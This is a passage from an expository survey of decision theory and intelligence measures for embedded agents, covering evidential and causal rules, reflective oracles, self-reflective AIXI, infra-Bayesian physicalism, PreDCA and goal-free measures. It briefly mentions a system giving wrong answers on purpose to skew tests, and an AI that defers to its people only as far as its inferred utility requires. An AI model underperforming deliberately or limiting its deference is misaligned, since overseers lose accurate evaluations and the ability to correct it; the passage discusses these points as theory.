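Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same result as intervening on the next action, because an intervention carries no evidence. But once the agent has acted, the action is part of *h* and counts as evidence under all three rules. In their version of the kitten problem, infected agents pet the kitten 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%. A causal agent that puts its chance of infection at 50% doesn't treat its choice as evidence of infection, so it pets the kitten. It then raises its estimate to 80%.

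### When should the agent see a doctor?

In a longer version of the problem, the agent first decides whether to see a doctor, which removes the parasite but reduces utility by 4. An agent that doesn't see the doctor always meets a kitten if it is healthy, and meets one with probability 0.2 if it is infected. Petting the kitten adds 1 to utility, and an untreated infection subtracts 10. Everitt and colleagues calculate the evidential values of seeing the doctor and of leaving the kitten alone. The other values in the table follow from their definitions.

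| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| See the doctor | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| No doctor, leave the kitten | −4.29 | −3.55 | −5 |
| No doctor, pet the kitten | −6.07 | −6.89 | −4.4 |

The action-evidential agent assigns probability 0.4 to meeting no kitten, which would mean that it is infected. If it meets a kitten and leaves it alone, its chance of infection is only 1/21. Staying at home and leaving any kitten alone is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.29, so the agent prefers to see the doctor. The policy-evidential agent treats its plan to leave the kitten alone as evidence from the start, which lowers its estimate of the chance of infection from 50% to about 35%, and it stays at home. The causal agent keeps its estimate at 50% and sees the doctor, although it would pet any kitten it met.

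The policy-evidential result depends on a small detail of the model. Every agent acts twice, so an infected agent that meets no kitten still makes a second move, which has no effect and is equally likely to go either way. Conditioning on the policy fixes this empty move too, which halves the weight of the cases where an infected agent meets no kitten. Without the empty move, the plan is worth −5.12 and the policy-evidential agent also sees the doctor. Conditioning then removes only histories where the agent pets a kitten, and healthy agents account for more of those than infected ones.

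Everitt and colleagues describe this rule as taking into account "the kind of agent I am". That suggests conditioning on a disposition, which the agent has whether or not it meets a kitten. If 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy ones are disposed to leave kittens alone, having this disposition lowers the chance of infection to 20%, and the plan is worth −2. The formal definition refers only to actions in the history, so it can't condition on a disposition. Kosoy's evidential measure can, because a program in the machine's memory fixes the agent's response to kittens even if none appears.

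### Refusing to look into the box

Evidential agents can also have a reason to avoid free information. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem may look into the closed box before choosing, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. After looking, even an evidential agent will take both boxes, because it already knows what is in the closed box and the other adds $1,000. The action-evidential value of looking is therefore $501,000, while not looking and then taking only the closed box is worth $990,000. The action-evidential agent therefore refuses to look, as does the policy-evidential agent. The causal agent is indifferent, since it will take both boxes either way.

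The causal agent can do better if, before the prediction, someone offers it a $300,000 contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The fine makes taking one box the better choice, so the predictor fills the box and the agent ends up with $700,000, compared with the $501,000 it expects without the contract. Both evidential agents decline the contract because they intend to take one box anyway.

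Everitt and colleagues judge the rules by how much utility they obtain. By that standard, the causal rule fails in Newcomb's problem and the evidential rules fail in the kitten problem, so Everitt and colleagues accept none of them as the final answer.

The causal value also depends on how the modeller divides uncertainty between the hidden state and later chance events. The modeller can merge all the hidden states into one and attribute what they determined to chance, without changing the probability of any history. The evidential values stay the same, but the causal value now equals the action-evidential one, and the causal agent stops petting kittens. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for choosing the division.

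### Which events are the agent's action?

All three values assume that the model already labels some events as the agent's actions. A model that describes the world in terms of atoms or cells has no such labels. Caspar Oesterheld argues in *Naturalized Induction* that this is a problem for both evidential and causal decision theory, because an agent that wants to condition on "I press the button" has to know which physical events count as that action.

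In another of his examples, related to the two-world one above, two similar agents with the same utility function live in the same world, each in a room with a button. Pressing the first agent's button adds 1 unit of utility, and pressing the second's subtracts 50. You know that the first agent is you. If the second agent also counts as you, you could be in either room, and pressing is the wrong choice under both causal and evidential decision theory. If the second agent is only similar to you, a causal agent presses and expects to gain 1 unit. An evidential agent still doesn't press if the two agents tend to act alike, because its pressing would be evidence that the other agent presses too, for a total of −49.

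Oesterheld objects to counting a physical process as the agent whenever their outputs match, because two processes can have the same output and still differ internally. For example, merge sort and insertion sort always put a list in the same order, but by different steps. He suspects there is no objective fact about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. For choosing actions, though, a match in output may be all that matters, and his own alternative relies on correlations between outputs.

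The alternative adds a fictional copy of the agent, which he calls a "logical zombie", to every world model. The copy has no physical effects. The agent pretends to be this copy and asks what its choice implies about the rest of the world. Worlds that contain nothing correlated with the copy don't affect the decision, so the agent never has to find itself in a world model. Kosoy's March 2014 measure has a similar structure, with an ideal machine that affects the physical universe only through logical connections.

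A drawback of this method is that the agent can't learn anything from its own existence. In the two-world example, it never presses the button, even if the second world obviously contains no instance of the agent. The method also doesn't work for a causal agent, which would be indifferent between all actions because the fictional copy causes nothing. A commenter on *Naturalized Induction* replied that updateless decision theory, as its inventor first described it, already took this approach, and asked what the new version added.

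### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Even if an agent knows which actions are its own, it may be unable to predict them. Wyeth and Hutter showed that joint AIXI, which predicts its actions and percepts together, is not in its own class of hypotheses. Adding the agent to the class changes its beliefs and therefore its behaviour, and the new behaviour may again be missing from the class. When two agents predict each other, each addition to one agent's hypotheses can change what the other has to predict. In game theory, an agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability to what actually happens, including the other players' behaviour.

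Reflective oracles avoid this circularity. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "Does machine T output 1 with probability greater than *q*?", where T may itself consult the oracle. The oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly *q*, which lets it avoid a version of the liar paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced these devices as a foundation for game theory and proved that they exist as mathematical objects.

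An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions. If one action is worth 0.7 and another 0.4, the agent can describe a machine that outputs 1 with probability (1 + 0.7 − 0.4)/2 = 0.65 and ask the oracle whether that probability exceeds 1/2. If the two actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random. The agent is therefore a machine with access to the oracle, and it can belong to the class of machines it considers as hypotheses.

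*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used this construction to prove a result about agents that interact without knowing each other's strategies. The agents use Thompson sampling, in which each agent repeatedly draws one hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if it were true. This makes them explore enough to learn their environment, and their behaviour comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach to any computable game, even one whose rules the players don't know.

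The strategies in the 2025 result are limit-computable, which means a program can keep revising its approximation until it converges on the correct value, but there may be no way to tell how close it is at any point. This is a far weaker guarantee than a robot would need to trust the program's output after a fixed time.

### An agent that predicts its own next move

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, combines a reflective oracle with the action-evidential rule. Let ξ be the Solomonoff distribution over whole records of actions and percepts, with machines that can consult the oracle as its hypotheses. After history *h*, "self-reflective AIXI" takes the action *a* that maximises

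E_ξ[γ_t r_t + γ_(t+1) r_(t+1) + … | h, a],

where *r* is reward and γ is the discount weight. This agent is in its own class of hypotheses, so the usual guarantees for Bayesian prediction apply to its own actions as well as to its percepts. Unlike Everitt and colleagues' agents, it doesn't assume that it will carry out a plan after the next step. It predicts its later actions in the same way as any other event.

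Wyeth illustrates the advantage with a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into such a room because it always plans to behave properly there. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.8 for behaving properly in the room and 0 otherwise, and its actions go as intended 70% of the time. AIXI expects 0.8 from entering, while an agent that has learned to predict itself expects 0.56 and will prefer a safe detour with a reward of 0.6.

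The same modesty can stop the agent from doing something easy. In Wyeth's "sink or swim" example, an agent that swims very well wants to reach another island. After jumping into the water, it could also choose to sink. If staying put is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0, the agent jumps only if it believes it is more than 50% likely to choose to swim. Otherwise it stays on shore and never learns that it would have swum.

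Wyeth's main theorem was meant to show that self-trust solves this problem. It states that if the environment is deterministic and the agent is nearly certain of the correct hypothesis about the environment and its own rule of choice, then the agent's policy is nearly optimal. The policy stays nearly optimal if there is never a tie for the best action and the discounting is geometric. Wyeth later noted that the theorem is broken because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. He thinks the result is probably false as stated, though a special kind of oracle might repair it.

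The island example shows how near-certainty about the correct hypothesis can fail to help an agent evaluate an action. Suppose the agent gives 99% to the correct hypothesis, under which it follows its rule and stays on shore. The other 1% covers hypotheses under which it acts differently, and in most of those it jumps and sinks. To evaluate jumping, the agent conditions on having jumped. This eliminates the 99% hypothesis and leaves mostly hypotheses in which the agent drowns, so it stays on shore, as the 99% hypothesis predicts. Raising the 99% to 99.99% doesn't help, because the value of jumping still depends entirely on the other hypotheses.

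The "5 and 10" problem is an extreme case of this. An agent can take either $5 or $10. If it is certain that it will take the $5, the expected value of taking the $10 is zero divided by zero, and nothing prevents the agent from assuming that taking the $10 would turn out badly. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* uses an oracle that answers questions about conditional probabilities, including questions about programs that consult the oracle. The post proves that a consistent oracle of this kind exists and that an evidential agent using it solves the problem. Wyeth's distribution also avoids dividing by zero, because it gives every finite history some probability. But a tiny probability can still come mostly from misleading hypotheses, as in the island example.

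### Beliefs about whole universes

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google independently reached a similar design in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent averages these universes into a mixture ρ and updates their weights after every action as well as every percept. The mixture therefore contains a self-model, ρ(a | h), and a model of the environment, ρ(e | h, a).

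The paper defines two kinds of ideal agent. The "embedded best response" is the policy π that gives the highest expected discounted reward when it replaces the self-model and the environment model is kept. The "one-step planner" optimises only its next action and uses the self-model to predict its later actions, as Wyeth's agent does. A *k*-step version plans *k* actions ahead before it relies on the self-model. With *k* = 2, the agent on the island would jump, since it could plan to swim. But the cleaning robot would enter the irradiated room, since it would also plan to behave properly there. The right *k* depends on how far the agent can rely on its own hardware.

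Meulemans and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent to illustrate the value of updating on one's own actions. Suppose each copy gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agent assigns 45% probability to universes where both cooperate, 45% to universes where both defect, and 5% to each of the mixed outcomes. If it conditions on its own action, it expects the other copy to match it with probability 0.9. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and defecting 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, so it cooperates. A causal agent keeps the probability that the other copy cooperates at 50% whichever action it considers. It values cooperating at 0.3 and defecting at 0.6, so it defects.

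The 90% probability of matching outcomes is an assumption here, but a Solomonoff prior does favour universes with similar agents, because shorter programs can describe them. A program for a universe can store a 1,000-bit agent once and run it twice, whereas two unrelated agents might need 2,000 bits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

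The basic convergence theorem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* assumes that the agent's prior, ρ, has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive weight to the true universe, which includes the agent. For the best response to be well defined, ρ must also give every finite history positive probability. The agent's predictions of its percepts and its own actions then converge to the true probabilities, with probability one. The grain-of-truth assumption is hard to meet because changing the prior may change how the agent acts, and therefore the universe it has to predict. The paper meets the assumption in two ways, by using reflective oracles and by constructing a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that can consistently predict universes whose agents use the same predictor. Commenting on the paper, Wyeth placed this predictor halfway between his own approach and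 logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

The theorem concerns predictions along the history that actually occurs. It doesn't guarantee that the agent is right about what would follow from actions it never takes, so the theorem can hold for an agent that stays on the island forever. The paper's result for several agents has the same limitation. If they all have a grain of truth, their behaviour approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with the others', may be wrong. An equilibrium based on the true correlations requires further conditions.

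Wyeth doubts that it matters much whether an agent has joint beliefs about itself and its environment. He compares his agent with Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant of AIXI that updates its beliefs about its own policy only on its actions, and its beliefs about its environment only on its percepts. With reflective oracles, he argues, the two agents' distributions over histories differ by at most a constant factor, so a long enough history can override the initial difference. This is compatible with the example of the two copies, because a constant factor can easily decide a game that they play only once.

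*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) revisits the predictor that Wyeth's agent relies on. Wyeth warns that a theory of embedded agents with unlimited computation could turn out to be a "theory of nothing", since no computable universe contains such an agent.

### An ideal agent or a score?

Wyeth's definition describes an ideal agent but doesn't score other agents. The embedded best response comes closer to an intelligence measure, because finding it requires a value for every candidate policy π. Meulemans and colleagues use these values only to identify the best policy, but the same values could also rank the rest, much as Legg and Hutter's formula does.

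Such a ranking would reward an agent for choosing actions that are evidence of good outcomes, even when those actions don't cause them. In Everitt and colleagues' single-choice kitten problem, petting the kitten makes every agent better off by 1, infected or not, but its evidential value is −7, compared with −2 for leaving the kitten alone. The ranking would also leave much of the duality problem in place because, like Legg and Hutter's measure, it scores a policy that nothing in the environment can destroy.

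## Can intelligence be scored by which computations the universe runs?

An embedded agent is a program, and a universe may run that program once, many times or not at all. Kosoy and Appel built their 2021 theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, around this fact. Its hypotheses describe a physical world without singling out an agent, and an operation called the bridge transform determines which programs that world runs. If an anvil crushes the processor, the universe stops running the agent's program, and this can be scored as a loss in the theory.

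### The worst case over a set of distributions

A Bayesian agent has a single probability distribution. The usual learning guarantees require that distribution to give the true environment some probability, which an embedded agent's distribution rarely will. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy presents infra-Bayesianism as a theory for such cases. The agent holds a set of distributions and doesn't consider any of them more likely than the others. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under whichever distribution in the set is worst for that policy.

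Suppose the set contains two distributions. Policy A has an expected loss of 0.2 under the first and 0.7 under the second, while policy B has 0.5 under both. A Bayesian who weighted the two equally would choose A, which averages 0.45. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses B, because its worst case is 0.5 and A's is 0.7.

The sets also contain "contributions", which are like distributions except that their probabilities may add up to less than 1. To evaluate a policy, the theory keeps only the contributions in which the agent's program behaves as the policy prescribes, and takes the highest expected loss among them. If the agent were already certain what it would do, only the empty contribution would remain for any other policy, giving that policy a loss of zero, the best possible result. So the agent has to stay uncertain about its own future behaviour, or it runs into a form of the "5 and 10"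 problem.

### The bridge transform

A hypothesis in this theory covers both physics and mathematics. It is a set of contributions over pairs (y, x), where *x* is a state of the physical universe and *y* lists the outputs of all the programs under consideration. Some of these lists contain mistakes, such as 42 instead of 63 for 7 × 9, because the agent hasn't computed everything.

The bridge transform adds a third item, α, the set of lists compatible with what physically happens. If every list in α gives 63, the universe computes 7 × 9 somewhere. If the lists in α disagree, nothing physical depends on the answer. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a revision of the theory for which Kosoy supplied the mathematics, points out that in that case nobody could enter 7 × 9 into a working calculator, work it out in their head, or arrange 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

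The transform consists of all the ways to put weights on triples (y, α, x) that pass the following test:

1. The list *y* must belong to α.
2. Change the program outputs by any fixed rule, so that each *y* becomes some other list, and delete the weight of any triple whose new list is not in α.
3. Ignore α. The remaining weights on pairs must be one of the contributions that the original hypothesis allows, whichever rule we used in step 2.

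The idea is that we can alter any output that physics doesn't depend on without contradicting the hypothesis.

Kosoy and Appel's simplest case has one program, which outputs either 0 or 1. Suppose a lamp comes on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0, and the agent has no idea what the output is. "The universe doesn't run the program" means that α contains both outputs. Step 2 lets us move all the weight on this possibility to output 0, where the lamp is on with probability 0.2, so the probability that the program doesn't run and the lamp is on is at most 0.2. We can also move all the weight to output 1, where the lamp is off with probability 0.1, so the probability that the program doesn't run and the lamp is off is at most 0.1. The program therefore fails to run with a probability of at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the universe runs it with a probability of at least 0.7.

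In general, Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability of the program not running is 1 − *d*, where *d* is the total variation distance between the two physical distributions. This is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any single event, here 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The universe would have to run the program if the lamp always showed the output, but not if the lamp's state did not depend on the output.

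A reader asked whether ordinary probability would work instead, and Kosoy answered that it would make nearly every program count as running. Suppose the agent is certain that the output is 1. Changing the output to 0 always contradicts the hypothesis, so the agent can't give any weight to the program not running, even if the lamp has nothing to do with the program. Giving each output a 50% probability doesn't help. If a full distribution gave any weight to the program not running, moving all of that weight to one output or the other would push that output above 50%.

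This raises the question of whether there is an objective fact about which programs a universe runs. If a hypothesis assumes a mathematical fact, the transform treats that fact as physically present, although it may only be something the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent who has learned the fact is part of the universe, so the fact is present there. This reply helps two agents who know of each other to agree, but it doesn't cover a universe in which nobody has learned the fact. Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties.

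### The agent as one program among many

Let G be the agent's program and G(h) the computation that gives its action after history *h*. A hypothesis may imply that the universe contains no copies of the agent, one, or several. As in Kosoy's March 2014 measure, universes without the agent usually don't affect which policy is best, so hypotheses under which the agent probably exists have more influence. The agent can therefore learn from theories of its own origin, which the 2013 causal measure did not allow.

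The theory also removes the bridging laws whose length Kosoy's earlier priors counted. Kosoy and Appel argue that such laws privilege the observer. For example, an agent that predicts its camera's pixels can easily describe a world where physics changes whenever every pixel turns black, so it may give weight to the possibility that throwing a towel over the camera would change physics. But a camera is a complicated object when described in terms of physics, so a physical law that mentions it would take a great many bits to state.

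Adding a line of code that does nothing doesn't make the agent a different agent either. If a hypothesis takes it as known that two programs always give the same output, then every list in α agrees on this, and the universe runs either both programs or neither.

The theory still partly separates the agent from the world when it evaluates policies. Kosoy and Appel hold the agent responsible for its action after a history only if the universe really ran the agent's earlier steps in that history and the agent's computer gives correct answers. Assuming instead that the agent follows its policy after every history, as in updateless decision theory, would make it responsible for copies with false memories. They object to this because an agent can't learn without trusting its memory, but they describe their own rule as tentative. As a check, they prove that when an agent is separate from its environment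 and can't simulate itself, each policy has the same loss as in the ordinary theory.

The ontology problem takes a different form here, because the loss depends only on programs' outputs and on which programs the universe runs. Every hypothesis has these in common, whatever its physics. To define a loss for a diamond-maker, the programmer picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" has meaning. A history full of diamonds then counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it.

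The theory solves the problem with the philosophical assumption that facts about computations are the correct ontology. When a reader asked about the physical states, Kosoy replied that they weren't supposed to solve it. The programmer still has to choose the right simulation. If our universe only approximates the chosen theory, the transform may not find the simulation in it. Kosoy and Appel also leave open what to do if the theory of physics involves chance.

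### A score in bits

Once every policy has a loss, Kosoy and Appel score a program by how rarely a random policy does at least as well:

g(G) = −log Pr[L(π) ≤ L(G*)], with π drawn at random from ξ.

Here G* is the policy that G actually follows, and ξ is a baseline distribution over policies. To find L(π), we apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis in the prior and keep the cases where G behaves as π prescribes. We then find the worst expected loss for each hypothesis and average these losses, weighted by the prior. Kosoy and Appel don't state the base of the logarithm. With base 2, the score is in bits.

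Suppose an agent can encounter ten different histories and has two possible actions after each. There are then 2^10 = 1,024 policies, and suppose the baseline makes them equally likely. If no other policy achieves a loss as low as the agent's, the score is 10 bits. If 32 policies, including the agent's, achieve a loss at least that low, the score is 5 bits. An agent whose policy ties for the highest loss has a score of 0.

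The score compares different policies for the same program, so an agent gets no credit for pink unicorns that would exist whatever it did. The score also handles Newcomb's problem when the predictor has already acted, because the hypothesis links the contents of the box to the output of G. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes such agents as using functional decision theory, a relative of updateless decision theory. If Newcomb's problem allows only two policies and they are equally likely, the one-boxer scores 1 bit and the two-boxer scores 0.

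Legg and Hutter's score adds up the reward an agent obtains, whereas this one measures how unlikely a randomly chosen policy is to do as well. The two can differ greatly. If one policy in 1,024 has a loss of 0.500 and all the others have 0.501, an agent that follows the best policy scores 10 bits for reducing the loss by only 0.001. If half of all policies cut the loss from 0.9 to 0.1, an agent that follows one of them scores only 1 bit.

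Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior for the baseline, so that shorter policies are more likely. Under this prior, a policy with a 200-bit description has a probability of at least 2^(−200). The agent's own policy is always among those that do at least as well as the agent, so an agent with that policy can't score above 200 bits. A very short program therefore can't score very high, however well it performs. For the same reason, no physicalist AIXI has an infinite score. Kosoy and Appel expect that, with unlimited time, agents can have arbitrarily high finite scores, but they haven't proved it.

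### Finding agents and inferring their goals

Kosoy later used the score in PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a proposal for an AI that works out who its users are and what they want. If we don't know a program's goal, we can calculate its score *g* for each candidate utility function U and give U a weight proportional to

2^(g − K(U)),

where K(U) is the complexity of U. A goal gets more weight if it is simple and if few random policies would serve it as well as the program does.

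The metatickle measure had trouble with Alice, whose design owed more to natural selection than to her own goals. Suppose again that a 100-bit utility function counts her descendants and a 105-bit one describes her own goals. If one random policy in 2^20 would leave as many descendants as hers, and one in 2^30 would serve her own goals as well, the exponents are 20 − 100 = −80 and 30 − 105 = −75. Her own goals are then 32 times as probable. This method scores a goal by how well Alice's behaviour serves it, rather than by whether the goal would have produced her, as the metatickle method does. It may still misidentify the goals of people who consistently act against their deepest values.

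The quantity g − K(U) also indicates whether something is an agent at all. For example, a utility function for the goal of being exactly a particular table would have to contain a complete description of that table, so K(U) would be huge, even though the table could be said to be extremely good at achieving the goal.

A reader worried that the same trick might work for people. Suppose a brain has a 100,000-bit description and makes a million independent yes-or-no choices. If the baseline makes all policies equally likely, the goal "do exactly what this brain does" scores 1,000,000 bits with a complexity of only about 100,000, so it would beat any sensible account of what the person wants. A simplicity prior for the baseline removes the advantage, because the score then can't exceed the roughly 100,000 bits that describe the brain's policy. The inferred goal therefore depends heavily on the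 choice of baseline.

PreDCA applies these tools to each hypothesis about the universe. The AI first looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented the universe from running the AI's program by following a different policy, such as a programmer who could have chosen not to write it. The AI rejects the hypothesis if any precursor looks like a hostile outsider, such as a superintelligence that simulates the AI's surroundings to trick it. Otherwise it picks out the humans among the precursors, infers their utility functions and acts on some combination of them. It uses the utility functions people had before it existed, so it gains nothing by changing what they want.

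Kosoy identified several weaknesses. If a hypothesis makes it certain that the programmer builds the AI, supposing otherwise leaves only an empty contribution, and the definition of a precursor breaks down. She suggested using less specific versions of the hypothesis then. She had no concrete plan for the classifier that separates humans from hostile outsiders. Once the AI is confident that it has identified the right people, it will defer to them only as far as the inferred utility function requires.

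*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* expresses doubt that even a very capable framework could separate what people broadly agree on from the quirks of their civilization, given people's many systematic biases. The score makes this harder, because a bias that people act on consistently will look like a goal they pursue well.

### The monotonicity principle

The lamp example gave only a lower limit of 0.7 on the probability that the universe runs the program. The upper limit is always 1, because a closer look at the world might reveal small details that depend on the program. Suppose the loss is 1 if the universe runs a program that simulates someone being tortured, and 0 otherwise. The worst-case loss is then 1 whatever the agent does, because the program might always be running undetected.

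Kosoy and Appel therefore require that the loss never go down when the universe runs fewer computations and everything else stays the same. They call this the monotonicity principle. In Kosoy's example, an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and a green room. Adding an experience can't raise the loss, so the losses might be 1 for neither, 0.6 for red only, 0.3 for green only and 0.2 for both. Even if the red room is a torture chamber, the agent can't prefer having no experience to being in that room.

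For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst outcome, and extra copies of itself can never make things worse. For other agents, nothing is worse than the destruction of everything they care about, and adding a separate world can never make things worse. As one reader objected, people easily imagine outcomes worse than death.

Kosoy and Appel offered four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility:

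- Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists. People needed centuries to stop treating their own minds as special, and our ancestors had no need for physicalism.
- The formalism is wrong. One could consider only the cases in which the universe runs as few programs as possible, but the transform would then lose some of its useful properties.
- Nobody can be certain what death is like, so an agent always gives some probability to an afterlife. A preference for death over suffering might really be a belief that death isn't the end.
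- The principle is correct, and we should accept its consequences.

A commenter defended the last response by arguing that evolution gave people powerful drives to avoid certain kinds of suffering, and that a wish not to exist may be a side effect of those drives. This might explain the wish, but it doesn't show that the wish is mistaken. About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection to it, and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

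Kosoy and Appel also argued that the principle might do little harm in practice. An AI that obeyed it while serving a human's goals would choose badly between destroying everything and a future worse than destruction, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone terribly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some of them terrible, though it would usually have no reason to.

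That defence concerns the design of an AI but doesn't help an intelligence measure, which should work for any goal. As long as the hypothesis leaves the agent's behaviour open, every policy has a worst-case loss of 1 under the torture loss above. Every program therefore scores 0 bits, whether it is brilliant at preventing torture or does nothing.

### Removing the principle

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops the second response. Its "conservative" bridge transform starts from the cases in the original transform where the universe runs as few programs as possible, and adds only what it needs to form a valid hypothesis. In effect, a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. In the lamp example, the probability that the universe runs the program becomes exactly 0.7, whereas the original transform allowed anything from 0.7 to 1.

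If that program is the torture simulation, an agent that can disconnect it from everything else, including the lamp, now reduces the expected loss from 0.7 to 0 by doing so. Policies no longer all tie, so the score can reward the agent for disconnecting it. The revision also allows more ways to define the loss of a selfish agent with several copies, whereas Kosoy and Appel's version counted only the best-off copy.

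However, under the conservative transform, learning more can introduce possibilities that the agent had ruled out. Take one program with possible outputs 1 and 2, and a universe with only one physical state. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the universe doesn't run the program under this transform. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the universe does run it, although the description of the physical state hasn't changed. Under the original transform, both results were possible from the start. The revision therefore makes the question of objectivity harder, because a change in the agent's mathematical knowledge can change which programs count as running.

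Kosoy thinks part of the monotonicity principle will still hold in any theory of how such agents learn. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't become confident that one isn't, because the program might be running somewhere the agent hasn't looked. An agent that tries to prevent torture could then have a well-defined score without being sure that it had succeeded.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap. Nobody has proved a bound on these agents' regret, which is how much worse they do than the best policy while learning. Such a proof will probably have to assume that the agent's memory is intact, so it wouldn't cover an agent whose memory the environment can damage. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative" and uses it to work out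 which computations a quantum universe runs.

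## Can intelligence be measured without fixing a goal, and can it be tested?

Most of the measures for embedded agents score a program against one given utility function, and for some utility functions the best program does almost nothing. Suppose utility is the fraction of time that the machine's output register holds a 0. A program that writes 0 once and halts scores 1, which is more than a program that learns physics and plays chess but occasionally writes a 1. Kosoy named this the degeneracy problem.

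Legg and Hutter's measure seems to avoid fixing a single goal because rewards come from the environment, so an average over environments is also an average over goals. A measure with a single utility function doesn't average over goals. Kosoy and Appel's random-policy score limits how high a very short program can score, but it still rates a program by how well it serves one goal. Kosoy therefore wondered whether an agent could be called intelligent without naming a goal in advance.

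### Reading the goal from storage

Her March 2014 post offers a way to do this. It attaches a storage device to the ideal machine, the imaginary one that always works as designed. The innate model N says only that the device initially holds a program *u* that computes some utility function. The score of an agent program *q* is

I(q) = E_T[E_D[E_L[u(Y(D); X(T)) | Q(X(T)) = q]] | N].

The only change from her other formula is that *u* comes from the ideal universe X and assigns a value to the physical universe Y. Since T has a Solomonoff prior, this amounts to drawing a goal at random, with shorter goals more likely. If the device holds goal A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, a program that serves A perfectly and ignores the others scores 0.5. A program that reads the device and achieves 0.8 on whichever goal it finds scores 0.8.

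Kosoy called such a program a "proto-agent". Until it reads *u*, it cannot determine which of its copies in the physical universes share its goal and so count as the same agent.

This measure underrates agents with a built-in goal. A program that runs a paperclip factory very well, whatever the device holds, gets credit only for goals that paperclips happen to serve. The average also still includes degenerate goals, many of which are short. If goals about the output register have 90% of the weight, a program that achieves only those goals scores 0.9, while one that achieves 0.85 on every goal scores 0.85.

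### Goals that serve many ends

A 2025 proposal defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, such as gathering energy, which help with almost any final goal. Capable agents would therefore have these goals in common even if their final goals differed. A machine that makes only paperclips isn't less intelligent because it fails to make staples, but both it and a staple maker would learn to harness energy. The word "tends" implies testing agents across many environments, so that one piece of bad luck doesn't count against a good strategy.

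The proposal then derives goals from the ways in which equally intelligent agents of the same design can still differ. Suppose an agent can go left or right from a starting point, and then stays where it is. It assigns a value to each of the three positions and moves to the side with the higher value. If left is worth 3 and right is worth 5, the start must be worth 5 for the values to be consistent. If we raise both left and the start to 8, the agent will go left as competently as it used to go right. If we change only the start, the values become inconsistent. The values of left and right can vary freely as long as the start is adjusted to match, so they play the part of a goal.

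The definition is rough, and the score still depends on what the agent wants. An agent that wants to die as soon as possible gathers no energy, even if it pursues that goal intelligently, and a very impatient agent neglects long-term resources. Both can score too low for their ability. Other agents can score too high. Some might believe in Newtonian physics and want to build arrangements of matter that, unknown to them, work as quantum computers. They would gain computing power by accident and score higher than equally able agents with other goals.

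One commenter objected that instrumental goals matter only in games with several turns, whereas intelligence should also show in a single move. The reply was that agency mostly concerns longer games, and that testing accuracy on single questions would give misleading results for a system that gives wrong answers on purpose. Embedded agents add another difficulty because someone has to define "energy" for universes with unfamiliar physics, which raises the same ontology problem as defining "diamond".

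### Complex but predictable behaviour

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, leave out external goals altogether. Their agent is an automaton occupying a finite part of a world like the Game of Life, in which every cell follows the same local rule and patterns of cells can carry out any computation. Its behaviour *b* is the record of its inputs and outputs. Its "interactivity" over the next T steps is

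K(b_t … b_(t+T−1)) − K(b_t … b_(t+T−1) | b_0 … b_(t−1)).

The first term is the length of the shortest program that prints the future behaviour. The second is the length of the shortest program that does so when given the past behaviour. The world itself serves as the reference machine, so nobody has to choose one separately.

Suppose an automaton outputs one bit per step for 1,000 steps while its inputs stay constant:

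- If it always outputs 0, both terms are tiny and its interactivity is about zero.
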